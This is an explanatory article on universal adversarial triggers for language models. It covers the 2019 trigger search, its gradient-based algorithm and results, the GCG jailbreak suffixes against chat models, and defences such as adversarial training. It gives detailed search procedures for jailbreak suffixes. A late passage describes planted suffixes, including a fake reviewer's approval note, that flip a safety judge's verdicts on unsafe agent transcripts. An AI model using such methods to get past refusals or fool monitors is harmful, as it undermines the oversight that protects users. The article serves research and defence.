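# Adversarial training against universal triggers in language models

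## What a universal trigger is, and what the 2019 paper did

A universal trigger is a short, fixed string of text that makes a language model fail in the same way on almost any input that contains it. The first examples date from 2019 and worked on models far smaller than today's chatbots. Attackers have since used the same idea against chat models, and developers have tried to train models to resist it.

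In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tested a sentiment classifier, a program that labels film reviews positive or negative. Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of every review cut the share of positive reviews it labelled correctly from 86.2% to 29.1%. With the words added, it labelled a review that called its film "thoroughly delightful" as negative. The three words express no opinion and were not tailored to any one review.

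### The basic terms

Before a language model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The model's weights are the adjustable numbers that turn these embeddings into an output. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired answer. The gradient shows which way to adjust each weight by giving how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An attacker can leave the weights alone and use the same calculation to look for changes to the input that would bring the model closer to a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

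That calculation needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attackers slightly differently in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where they also know the training data. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to study such attackers is to test a system against the worst case.

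In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that leads a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. For text, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also require, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, that a human reader would still put the original and altered text in the same class.

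If someone writes "awful" in front of a glowing review and the classifier labels the review negative, it is hard to call that a malfunction. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a lexicon to keep sentiment words out of their film-review triggers. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack on another classifier and got triggers full of such words. In their tests, the phrase "bad bad bad", which they picked by hand, cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. Their search produced "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy to under 9%. That drop is larger than the one in the 2019 case, but it is weaker evidence of a defect, since a human reader might also hesitate over a review that opens that way.

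Papers on universal triggers often use two measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly with the trigger added, and attack success rate is the share on which it makes the error the attacker intended. With only two labels, each measure determines the other, so 29.1% accuracy on positive reviews means that the model labeled the other 70.9% negative, as the attacker wanted. The classifier already got 13.8% of these reviews wrong without a trigger, so the three words added about 57 percentage points of error. With three or more labels, accuracy no longer determines attack success rate, because the model can make errors other than the one the attacker intended.

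### One attack for every input

Most adversarial examples are built for one input, so the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem for each one. In a universal attack, the attacker searches once, over a sample of typical inputs, for a single string that works well on average, and then pastes it into new inputs.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons why this raises the threat. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals when using the trigger, and whoever finds it can share it with people who have no technical knowledge. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle images and sound as well as text, similarly ranks universal attacks above tailored ones because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation. NIST also lists a universal attack on a commercial product, the malware detector sold by the security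 firm Cylance, though as a demonstration by researchers and not as something criminals had used.

With a universal trigger, the attacker has to use the same string on every input, so the attack will fail on some. These strings also tend to look like gibberish, which Arockiaraj and colleagues think simple heuristics could catch.

In security research, "trigger" can also mean a planted trigger, or backdoor, which is a string that somebody trained into the model on purpose. According to NIST, the attacker adds a pattern to some of the training examples and later adds the same pattern to the inputs they want the model to get wrong, which requires control over both the training data and the inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines harmless planted strings that switch the language in which a model writes. These strings act partly through the same internal components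 that the model uses for ordinary French or German.

Universal triggers like those in the 2019 paper exploit weaknesses that a model acquires during normal training on ordinary data. An attacker finds these triggers by searching. Someone plants a backdoor deliberately, by contrast, so a defender has a particular pattern to look for. An ordinary model has no fixed list of bad strings, and deleting the one an attacker found does nothing about the others.

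### From images to chat models

The idea came from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern of pixel changes that would make a network mislabel almost any photograph. Write k(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and v for the pattern. They asked for a v that satisfies two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, so that the pattern stays too faint to notice;
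- P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, so that the label changes for nearly all natural images.

Their method goes through sample images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest adjustment that would change it, then shrinks the pattern if it has become too strong. On 50,000 images not used in the search, the finished patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they targeted. No pixel value changed by more than 10, in images whose largest values averaged about 250.

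One pattern can fool a network on thousands of unrelated pictures because the network has similar weak spots across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would give each of many images a different label, and found that the directions of these changes cluster in a small part of the space of possible changes. A random pattern of a given strength fooled one of the networks on about 10% of images, while a random pattern of the same strength drawn from the 100 most important shared directions fooled it on nearly 38%. When they ran the search for a universal pattern on the same images in a different order, they got patterns that had little in common pixel by pixel, so the universal pattern is far from unique.

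This method can't be applied directly to text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, and readers can see any added word. Two groups found ways around this in 2019. Behjati and colleagues, who include the first author of the image paper, attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Inserting one adversarial word cut its accuracy from 93% to 50%, while five random words lowered it by only about 5 points. The effect of a single word depends heavily on the type of network. A version that reads each article in both directions still scored 89% after one adversarial word and fell to 29% after three. Wallace and colleagues, working in parallel, used a stronger search and attacked question answering and text generation models as well as classifiers.

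*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a variant of the search to find shared tokens that help a model instead of harming it. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 trigger paper. With the nonsense words from this search placed after each film review, a model never trained in sentiment analysis classified 91% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% using a sensible handwritten prompt.

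Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, then used the search for attacks again, this time on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which they describe as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The worry about "bad bad bad" doesn't apply here, because although extra words can change what a film review means, they should never make a model carry out a request that it should refuse.

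### The tasks

Later work repeatedly uses four tasks from the 2019 paper. The film reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 11,855 review sentences that paid annotators rated from very negative to very positive. Wallace and colleagues used the version with two labels.

SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The model reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "The man is asleep", and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction or neutral. The attacker adds one word to the front of the hypothesis.

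In SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the model answers a question by picking out a stretch of words from a paragraph, so the trigger must contain the wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues fixed a target answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for every question that begins with "where", and used the search to choose the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only when the model returned exactly the target.

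The last task is open-ended writing with GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. This task has no label to flip, and GPT-2's output depends on the user's own words, so no fixed string can force the same sentence every time. The attack therefore aims for a type of content, and Wallace and colleagues chose racist text. They measured success by labelling 100 samples by hand, and they concede that such judgements are highly subjective, so these figures are less reliable than those for the other tasks.

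### An attack without a defence

In the 2019 paper, Wallace and colleagues describe a method of attack and analyse why it works, but they offer no defence. They did not retrain any model on their triggers or test a filter against them. In their closing paragraph, they leave it to future work to "attribute and defend against errors caused by adversarial triggers". The experiments on training against triggers come from other papers.

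Most of those experiments use adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it, paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to answer correctly despite the attacks. The trainer usually makes new attacks during training, because old ones stop working as the model changes.

Adversarial training is older than text triggers. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical in 2014 by finding a way to produce adversarial images with very little computation. It cut their network's error rate on adversarially altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and slightly reduced its error rate on ordinary digits. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but warns that it requires a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data.

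Each of those digits had its own alteration. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations for images, also tried training against them, with much less success. They prepared ten universal patterns for one network and trained it further on images that each had a 50% chance of carrying one of the patterns. They then found a new pattern that changed 76.2% of the retrained network's labels, compared with 93.7% for the original network. When they repeated the process with ten more patterns, the figure rose to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

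## How the search for a trigger works

A universal trigger has to push a model towards one chosen answer on inputs that the attacker hasn't seen yet. Wallace and colleagues write this as a minimisation problem:

t* = argmin_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here t is the trigger, which is the only thing that changes during the search. The input x comes from a dataset D, and f(t; x) is the model's output when t precedes x. The attacker's chosen answer is ỹ. The loss L is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability, and E is the average over inputs.

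*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a paper on a software toolkit for trigger searches, argues that people who attack chatbots, search engines and image generators are all solving this problem, and that good methods spread slowly between fields.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁸ six-token triggers. Wallace and colleagues took their shortcut from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which swapped single characters to fool a news classifier. *HotFlip* runs the classifier once forward to get the loss and once backward to get the gradient, then uses that gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap. An exact search for the best swap would have to run the classifier once for each one.

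### The algorithm, step by step

The attacker first picks a length. For the three-word film-review trigger, the search starts from "the the the" and then repeats these steps:

1. The program puts the current trigger in front of each review in a batch of positive reviews, runs the model, and computes the loss for the label "negative".
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger word. The program averages the gradients over the batch, which leaves one gradient, g, for each of the three positions.
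3. At each position, the program scores every token in the vocabulary with the dot product (e′ − e) · g, where e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of the possible replacement. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The score estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, so lower is better.
4. The program keeps the k tokens with the lowest scores. For film reviews, k was 20.
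5. Working from left to right, it puts each of these tokens into the trigger, runs the model on the batch again, and keeps whichever version has the lowest true loss.
6. It moves on to a new batch and starts again, until the trigger settles.

Averaging the gradients over the batch makes the trigger universal. If a swap would help the attack on one review and hurt it on another, the two gradients partly cancel, and the swap gets a poor score. Wallace and colleagues found that scoring the whole vocabulary took less computation than a single forward pass for every model they attacked.

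In step 5, the program can carry several versions of the trigger forward instead of one. This is a beam search, and the number of versions is the beam size. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates, the program tries 20 replacements in each of five versions and keeps the best five of the resulting 100 before moving to the next position. It may therefore keep a word that does little alone until it finds another word that works well with it.

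The starting words don't matter much. Wallace and colleagues also tried starting the search from the token nearest the centre of all the embeddings, and from several random triggers, and got similar losses. They take this as a sign that many effective triggers exist.

They also tried a more obvious method, which moves each embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and then picks the nearest real token, but it took longer to converge. When Arockiaraj and colleagues tested a version of it, the trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews only from 91% to 68%, while the dot-product search brought it below 9%.

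### One replacement by hand

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the current token has the embedding (0, 0) and the averaged gradient is (−2, 1). Near the current token, the loss falls by 2 for each unit of movement along the first axis and rises by 1 for each unit along the second. A good replacement should therefore lie further along the first axis and lower on the second.

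Three candidates have embeddings (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). To show what the estimate leaves out, suppose the true loss at a point (x, y) is 5 − 2x + y + 2.5x². This invented function has the required loss of 5 and gradient of (−2, 1) at the current token.

| Candidate | Dot product with (−2, 1) | Estimated change | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 | −2 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
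| (0, −1) | 0 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 | −1 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 | −3 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

By the estimate, (1, −1) is the best replacement and should lower the loss by 3, but it lowers it by only 0.5. The candidate with the second-best score raises the loss, and the one with the worst score lowers it the most. These errors arise because the gradient gives the slope at the current token, but a swap jumps to a different point, and the loss may curve in between. The attacker can't take a smaller step to reduce the error, because there may be no token nearby. The search therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist, then runs a forward pass on each shortlisted candidate to measure its actual loss and choose among them.

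### How good the estimate is

On real models the estimate can be nearly as poor as in this example. GCG, the 2023 attack on chat models, ranks replacements by the same kind of estimate. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared GCG's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by true loss and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The error tends to grow with the distance between the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and penalising distant tokens raised the agreement to 0.285. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that models handle badly, similarly notes that the estimate is most accurate close to the current token and that GCG makes up for its errors by testing large batches of candidates.

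Li and colleagues compared only tokens already on the shortlist, so their figure can't be used to judge whether the shortlist beats a random draw from the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (2026) provides some evidence on this from similar searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Swaps that helped came almost evenly from all ranks of GCG's shortlist, but those near the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the gradient does seem to find a very good swap occasionally.

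An attacker may lose little by searching without the gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods on four open chat models, giving each the same amount of computation, and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. A method that replaces the gradient with random numbers, but still checks candidates by their true loss, averaged about 5, a difference that is not statistically significant. HotFlip, the most basic method, came last by a clear margin. The researchers optimised each trigger for one request, so the ranking might differ for universal triggers.

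In film-review experiments with universal triggers, Arockiaraj and colleagues also got similar results from random and gradient search. They drew triggers at random from the vocabulary and kept the one with the best true loss, which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, compared with 8.6% for the gradient search. However, they allowed sentiment words, which makes good triggers much easier to find by chance.

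Much of the search's success evidently comes from checking the true loss. A rough gradient is therefore good enough, because the search still uses the true loss to choose each swap. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from a forward pass. The random-number result is more worrying for a developer, because it means that keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection if outsiders can still read the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which are enough to compute the loss.

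### Results on classifiers

Wallace and colleagues used nearly the same search for every task and changed only the loss. For classifiers, the loss is the cross-entropy of the target label, −log p(ỹ). If the target label is "negative" and the model gives it a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3. At 90%, it is about 0.1.

The film-review model was a small network that reads each review in both directions. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on the development set, which is used for tuning, and measured the results on separate test reviews. There, the three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

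Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with diminishing returns. A single word brought accuracy on positive reviews down to 46%, and ten words brought it down to 13%. The first word lowered accuracy by about 40 points, the next two by about 17, and the following seven by about 16. An attacker who worries about detection can therefore get most of the effect with a very short trigger.

One attack on SNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another, targeted two models at once by averaging their gradients. The search started from the word "the" and tested 40 candidates in each round. Adding "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89% to 0.03% on one model and 0.15% on the other. The second model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

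"Nobody" may lower accuracy because it changes what the hypothesis means, but that is harder to say of "championship", which had almost the same effect, cutting accuracy to 0.83% and 0.06%. The attack was much weaker on pairs that really were contradictions, because of patterns in the SNLI data. The five best words lowered accuracy on those pairs by an average of 8 points on one model and 18 on the other.

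A wider beam helped little or not at all on classifiers. Testing more candidates at each position helped a lot, which would make sense if the gradient ranks candidates unreliably. Wallace and colleagues kept the beam width and the number of candidates small because they had few GPUs, and they suspected that a larger search would find stronger triggers.

### Results on reading comprehension

In SQuAD, the model predicts where the answer starts and ends, so the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the start and end of the wrong answer in the trigger. Beam search made a substantial difference on this task, and Wallace and colleagues used a beam size of 5 with 20 candidates.

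They found the triggers on 2,000 questions held out from the training data and tested them on the development set. The model was BiDAF, a reading-comprehension network that they picked because it was simple. An obvious worry is that any paragraph that starts with "new york" might attract a "where" question, with or without the other words. They therefore also tested the target answer alone:

| Question type | Number of questions | Success with the target answer alone | Success with the full trigger |
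|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The surrounding words clearly matter, though for "when" questions the date alone accounted for more than half of the effect. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72%, for "why" questions, but that comes from a shortened trigger on a different model.

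### Results on text generation

For GPT-2, the attacker collects examples of the kind of text the attacker wants the model to produce. The loss for each example is the sum of log(1 − p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives that token after the trigger, the user's text and the example's earlier tokens. This sum falls as p rises, so lowering it makes this kind of text more likely.

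Wallace and colleagues began with racist tweets as targets and other tweets as stand-ins for the user's text. They later found that thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, with no user text, worked about as well. The search tested 100 candidates for each position in a six-token trigger. GPT-2's tokens are often pieces of words, so a swap can change how the software splits the text. The program therefore turned the trigger back into text after each swap and split it again.

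"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" describes an attack on the smallest public version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. The researchers judged 63 of 100 samples generated with the trigger to be explicitly racist. One token of the trigger names a racial group, but when they used that word by itself, only 2 of 100 samples were explicitly racist, so the other tokens are responsible for most of the effect.

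The 63% figure is less reliable than the classifier results. In these samples, the model received only the trigger, with no user text after it, so the figure doesn't measure how well the trigger works across different inputs. Wallace and colleagues show a few successful examples with user text but give no success rate for that setting. There is also an error somewhere in the counts, since each sample got one of four labels but the shares in the appendix add up to 110%.

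### How GCG adapts the search to chat models

Zou and colleagues search for a trigger that makes a chat model likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request. The loss is the negative log probability of this opening. A model that has begun this way will probably go on to answer. They target only the opening because a request can be answered in many ways, and a full answer written for one request can't serve as the target for another.

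Restating the request in the target matters because, if the target were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that makes the model drop the original request and do something harmless instead.

GCG also changes how the search chooses a swap. Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for every position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, computes the true loss for each, and makes the one swap with the lowest loss. Then it computes a new gradient. After 500 steps it has tested 256,000 suffixes. The 2019 search instead works through the positions from left to right, using the gradients it computed at the start of the round.

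AutoPrompt, the 2020 method that GCG extends, chooses one position before each step and tests replacement tokens only there. If that position already holds a good token, most of the step is wasted. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests and measured how often each made a model produce an exact harmful sentence. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

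For universal suffixes, GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt depended on the model. Both methods had a 98% attack success rate on Vicuna, which was easy to attack, but on Llama-2 GCG reached 84% and AutoPrompt only 35%.

To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the gradients and losses from several requests. It first scales the gradients to the same length, so that no single request dominates. It begins with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start. They also included several models in the sum, to find suffixes that would work on models they had no access to.

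### Triggers that read like ordinary text

A filter that looks for rare words could catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". The trigger's words appear 14 times on average in the film-review data, while words in normal reviews average 6,700. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They wanted to know if an attacker could avoid such filters.

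Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search changes the numbers instead of changing the words directly. Since the numbers can change gradually, the search can follow the gradient in small steps and doesn't need to score word swaps. The numbers must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor English if they stray too far. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy under attack plus a small penalty for text to which GPT-2 assigned low probability.

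The natural trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%, while an eight-word trigger from the 2019 method cut it to 15.5%. On negative reviews, a natural trigger cut accuracy from 82.6% to 8.6%, and one from the 2019 method cut it to 2.9%. Both searches excluded sentiment words. On SNLI, both methods cut accuracy on entailment pairs to zero.

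Song and colleagues paid people to judge how natural the triggers seemed. When people compared a new trigger with an older one, 78% of their judgements favoured the new one, and 61% did when a normal text followed the trigger. In a separate test with one text at a time, people rated 44% of the new attack texts as natural, more than the 23% for older ones but well below the 83% for real texts.

Arockiaraj and colleagues, who also tested a defence, kept the 2019 search but restricted what it could choose. Their version shortlists 100 words for each position and keeps only combinations that follow common patterns of word types, such as adverb-adjective-noun. The score also penalises perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in this case GPT-2. They used a beam size of 5 because always taking the most damaging word tended to produce nonsense.

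Their search found "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy on positive reviews fell to as little as 4%, compared with 8.6% when they didn't restrict the words. The unrestricted search could have chosen the same phrase, so it probably stopped short of the best trigger. The phrase is a plain insult, so, like "sucks lifeless lifeless", it is weak evidence of a defect in the classifier. Song and colleagues had a harder task because their triggers had to express no opinion.

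### Searching without a chosen wrong answer

All the searches described so far need a target, such as a label, an answer or an opening phrase. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, dropped this requirement. For each of 14,824 ordinary instructions, they recorded the token a chat model was most likely to begin its reply with. They then looked for a short phrase that made this token less likely, regardless of which token replaced it.

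A small language model proposes the phrases, and reinforcement learning improves them by rewarding the model for those that score well. The search produces one phrase for each chat model under attack. Wu and colleagues added that phrase to every question in nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, scores fell by an average of 40.2 percentage points. A GCG suffix lowered the same models' scores by 24.3 points, and a trigger made with the 2019 method did not lower them on average.

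Each method kept its original objective, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the search algorithms. GCG searched for suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests, and any loss of general ability was a side effect. The new method's results also depend on which model proposes the phrases. With a different small model proposing them, the average loss was only 11.6 points, so a failed search would be weak evidence that a chat model is safe.

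Universal attacks also work on newer kinds of model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) reported that universal suffixes reversed a commercial model's correct decisions on 43% of 264 held-out documents.

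## What a successful trigger shows about the model

If a classifier mislabels one odd review, the cause may be something peculiar to that review. This explanation gets much weaker when the same three words make it mislabel most reviews. Wallace and colleagues therefore present triggers as a tool for studying models as well as attacking them. A string that works in almost any context should expose general rules the model has learned. Their argument that such models are brittle runs roughly as follows:

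1. Adding the trigger leaves the right answer unchanged.
2. The same tokens change the model's answer on most inputs.
3. The cause must therefore be a general pattern in how the model responds, and not a feature of any one input.
4. That pattern comes from the training data or from the model itself.

The argument depends heavily on the right answer staying the same when the trigger is added. If the added words change what the text means, the model's new answer may be correct.

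### When the trigger changes the meaning

Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words in their film-review triggers, and their search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which left accuracy on positive reviews at 8.6%. Random search, which did nearly as well, found "pointless sooooo lifeless". On negative reviews, "vividly thought-provoking captivating" cut accuracy from 89% to 9%.

The classifier may not be wrong in these cases. A text that begins "sucks lifeless lifeless" and continues with a sentence of praise expresses two conflicting opinions, and the dataset's label reflects only one of them. Many readers would call the text mixed, but the classifier has to choose between positive and negative. It does seem to give the trigger too much weight, since three words at the front nearly always outweigh everything after them. But that is a milder fault than 8.6% accuracy suggests. Measuring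 it properly would require asking people to label the reviews with the trigger attached.

Triggers without sentiment words are better evidence. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier that builds its word representations from characters. Adding the string "u^{b", which expresses no opinion, cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, a smaller drop than "sucks lifeless lifeless" caused.

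A ban on sentiment words can't remove every word associated with a label. One of the 2019 triggers, "comedy comedy blutarsky", made negative reviews look positive to the classifier. When Arockiaraj and colleagues counted words in the positive training reviews, leaving out very common ones, the three most frequent were "good", "funny" and "comedy". The word "comedy" describes a film's genre, not its quality. If the classifier treats it as praise, it is making a real mistake that probably comes from the data.

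Adding the word "nobody" made one SNLI model label almost every entailment pair a contradiction, but those labels may not be mistakes. "Nobody a man is playing a guitar" isn't grammatical English, but a reader might well take it as a denial, which the premise would then contradict. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) argue that the 2019 SNLI triggers change the meaning and that the model's answer remains correct.

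A similar argument may apply to triggers that contain no negation. "Sad" moved 94% of entailment pairs to neutral in the same model, and "championship" moved 98%. If the extra word counts as part of the hypothesis, the hypothesis mentions something that the premise doesn't support, and neutral is a defensible answer. Wallace and colleagues don't compare these triggers with random words on SNLI, so we can't tell whether any unsupported word has this effect or only certain ones.

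Atanasova and colleagues tested their objection on a fact-checking model, which reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They searched for one-word triggers that would cause each of the six possible label changes. Eight of the 18 top triggers, three for each change, were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". The effect was largest when the attacker wanted the model to label supported claims as refuted. In that case, the top ten triggers cut the model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.938 to 0.060.

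A second version of the search also favoured words that preserve the claim's meaning, as scored by a separate model trained to rate sentence similarity. Only one of the new top 18 words was a negation, and the F1 score on supported claims fell only to 0.702, about a quarter of the original drop. Some of that difference may arise because a search with two goals can miss strong triggers that satisfy both. The similarity scores can also be inaccurate. Still, the result suggests that much of the original attack's success came from changing the right answer.

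Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write 156 complete claims using trigger words from the second search, and annotators labelled them by hand. The fact-checking model scored 0.635 on these claims, compared with 0.866 on the original ones, so some of the effect remained with human labels. Because GPT-2 wrote new sentences instead of attaching a fixed word to old claims, the result is evidence of a weakness in the model but not of a universal one.

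### A different test for chat models

Whether a trigger preserves the prompt's meaning matters much less for chat models than for classifiers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a robust classifier keeps the same label when the input changes slightly, while a robust chat model avoids harmful output whatever the prompt. Researchers testing a chat model therefore don't need to establish that the prompt still means the same thing.

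This makes it easier to argue that the model is brittle, but the difficulty becomes deciding which replies are harmful. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used another language model as the judge in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* and found that it agreed with people 98.65% of the time.

Some models fall between the two kinds. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, reads a document and a question with a set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Liu and colleagues, who found universal suffixes for Jev in October 2026, barred the suffixes from containing any word that names the subject of the question. For example, a suffix for a question about sport couldn't mention sport or teams, so adding it couldn't change whether the document was about sport.

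This rule works less well when Jev judges whether an AI agent behaved safely. The most effective suffix was a note claiming that a reviewer had checked the agent's actions and found them safe. It changed Jev's verdict on 9 of 30 unsafe transcripts. The note would be relevant evidence if a real reviewer had written it. Jev's mistake is to rely on a statement that an attacker could have planted, which is different from reacting to meaningless words.

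### From many failures to a general pattern

A trigger that works on 99% of inputs is strong evidence of a general pattern in the model. The evidence is weaker for reading comprehension, where the 2019 triggers worked on 32% to 48% of questions, because success must also depend on something in the question or the paragraph.

Liu and colleagues searched for suffixes tailored to single documents and for universal suffixes meant to work on every document in a dataset. Across nine datasets, the tailored searches succeeded on 32% of their targets, while the universal suffixes worked on 43% of documents not used in the search. On one set of encyclopedia entries, the figures were 5% and 63%. The universal searches used many more queries, so they may simply have had more chances to find a strong suffix. But a suffix that exploited quirks of the documents used to find it would be very unlikely to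 work so well on new ones.

Suffixes made for a single request to a chat model often work on other requests. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG, the standard suffix search for chat models, to make 1,200 suffixes for Google's small open model Gemma2-2B. They optimised each suffix for one harmful request and tested it on 741. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ball and colleagues also found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

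Ball and colleagues also found that a trigger's success depends partly on the request. Many different suffixes worked on some requests, and almost none worked on others. The cause therefore lies partly in the input and not only in a general pattern. A universal trigger pushes the model in roughly the same direction on many inputs, but some inputs need a smaller push for the trigger to work.

### Words tied to a label

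For SNLI, the general pattern comes largely from the data. Earlier studies had found that some words in SNLI hypotheses appear much more often with one label than with the others. Wallace and colleagues checked if their triggers were words of this kind, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label, and a positive value means they occur together more often than they would if unrelated.

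Suppose a word occurs 300 times, 270 of them in contradictions, and a third of all words in the data occur in contradictions. The word is then 2.7 times as common in contradictions as chance would predict, so its PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.0. A rare word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would score higher, at log 3, or about 1.1, although three cases are weak evidence. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. In this example, that lowers the common word's score to about 0.6 and the rare word's to about 0.02.

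When all the words in SNLI are ranked by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, the ten trigger words that push a model towards contradiction all fall in the top 3% for that label. They include negations, with "nobody" ranked first, as well as "sleeping", "cats", "aliens" and "zombies". Eight of the ten trigger words for neutral rank in the top 2% for that label, among them "vacation", "siblings" and "winning".

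This match could be a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues also chose triggers without the gradient search. They took words with a high PMI for contradiction and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", to 1.45% with "tv" and to 3.77% with "naked". Someone with the training data but no access to the model could therefore find strong triggers by counting words.

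The result for "tv" also helps answer the objection about meaning, because "tv" did slightly more damage than "no" even though only "no" could turn a hypothesis into a denial. The model seems to associate both words with the contradiction label, whether or not they deny anything. "Nobody" therefore probably also works mainly through its link with that label, even if the model's answer is defensible.

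Hardly any triggers changed an answer to entailment. The five words that caused the most errors on contradiction pairs mostly changed the answer to neutral. In one model, the share of these pairs labelled entailment fell from 5.1% without a trigger to under 3% with any of the five. The link with PMI is also weaker here, as only five of the ten words found for entailment ranked in the top 5%.

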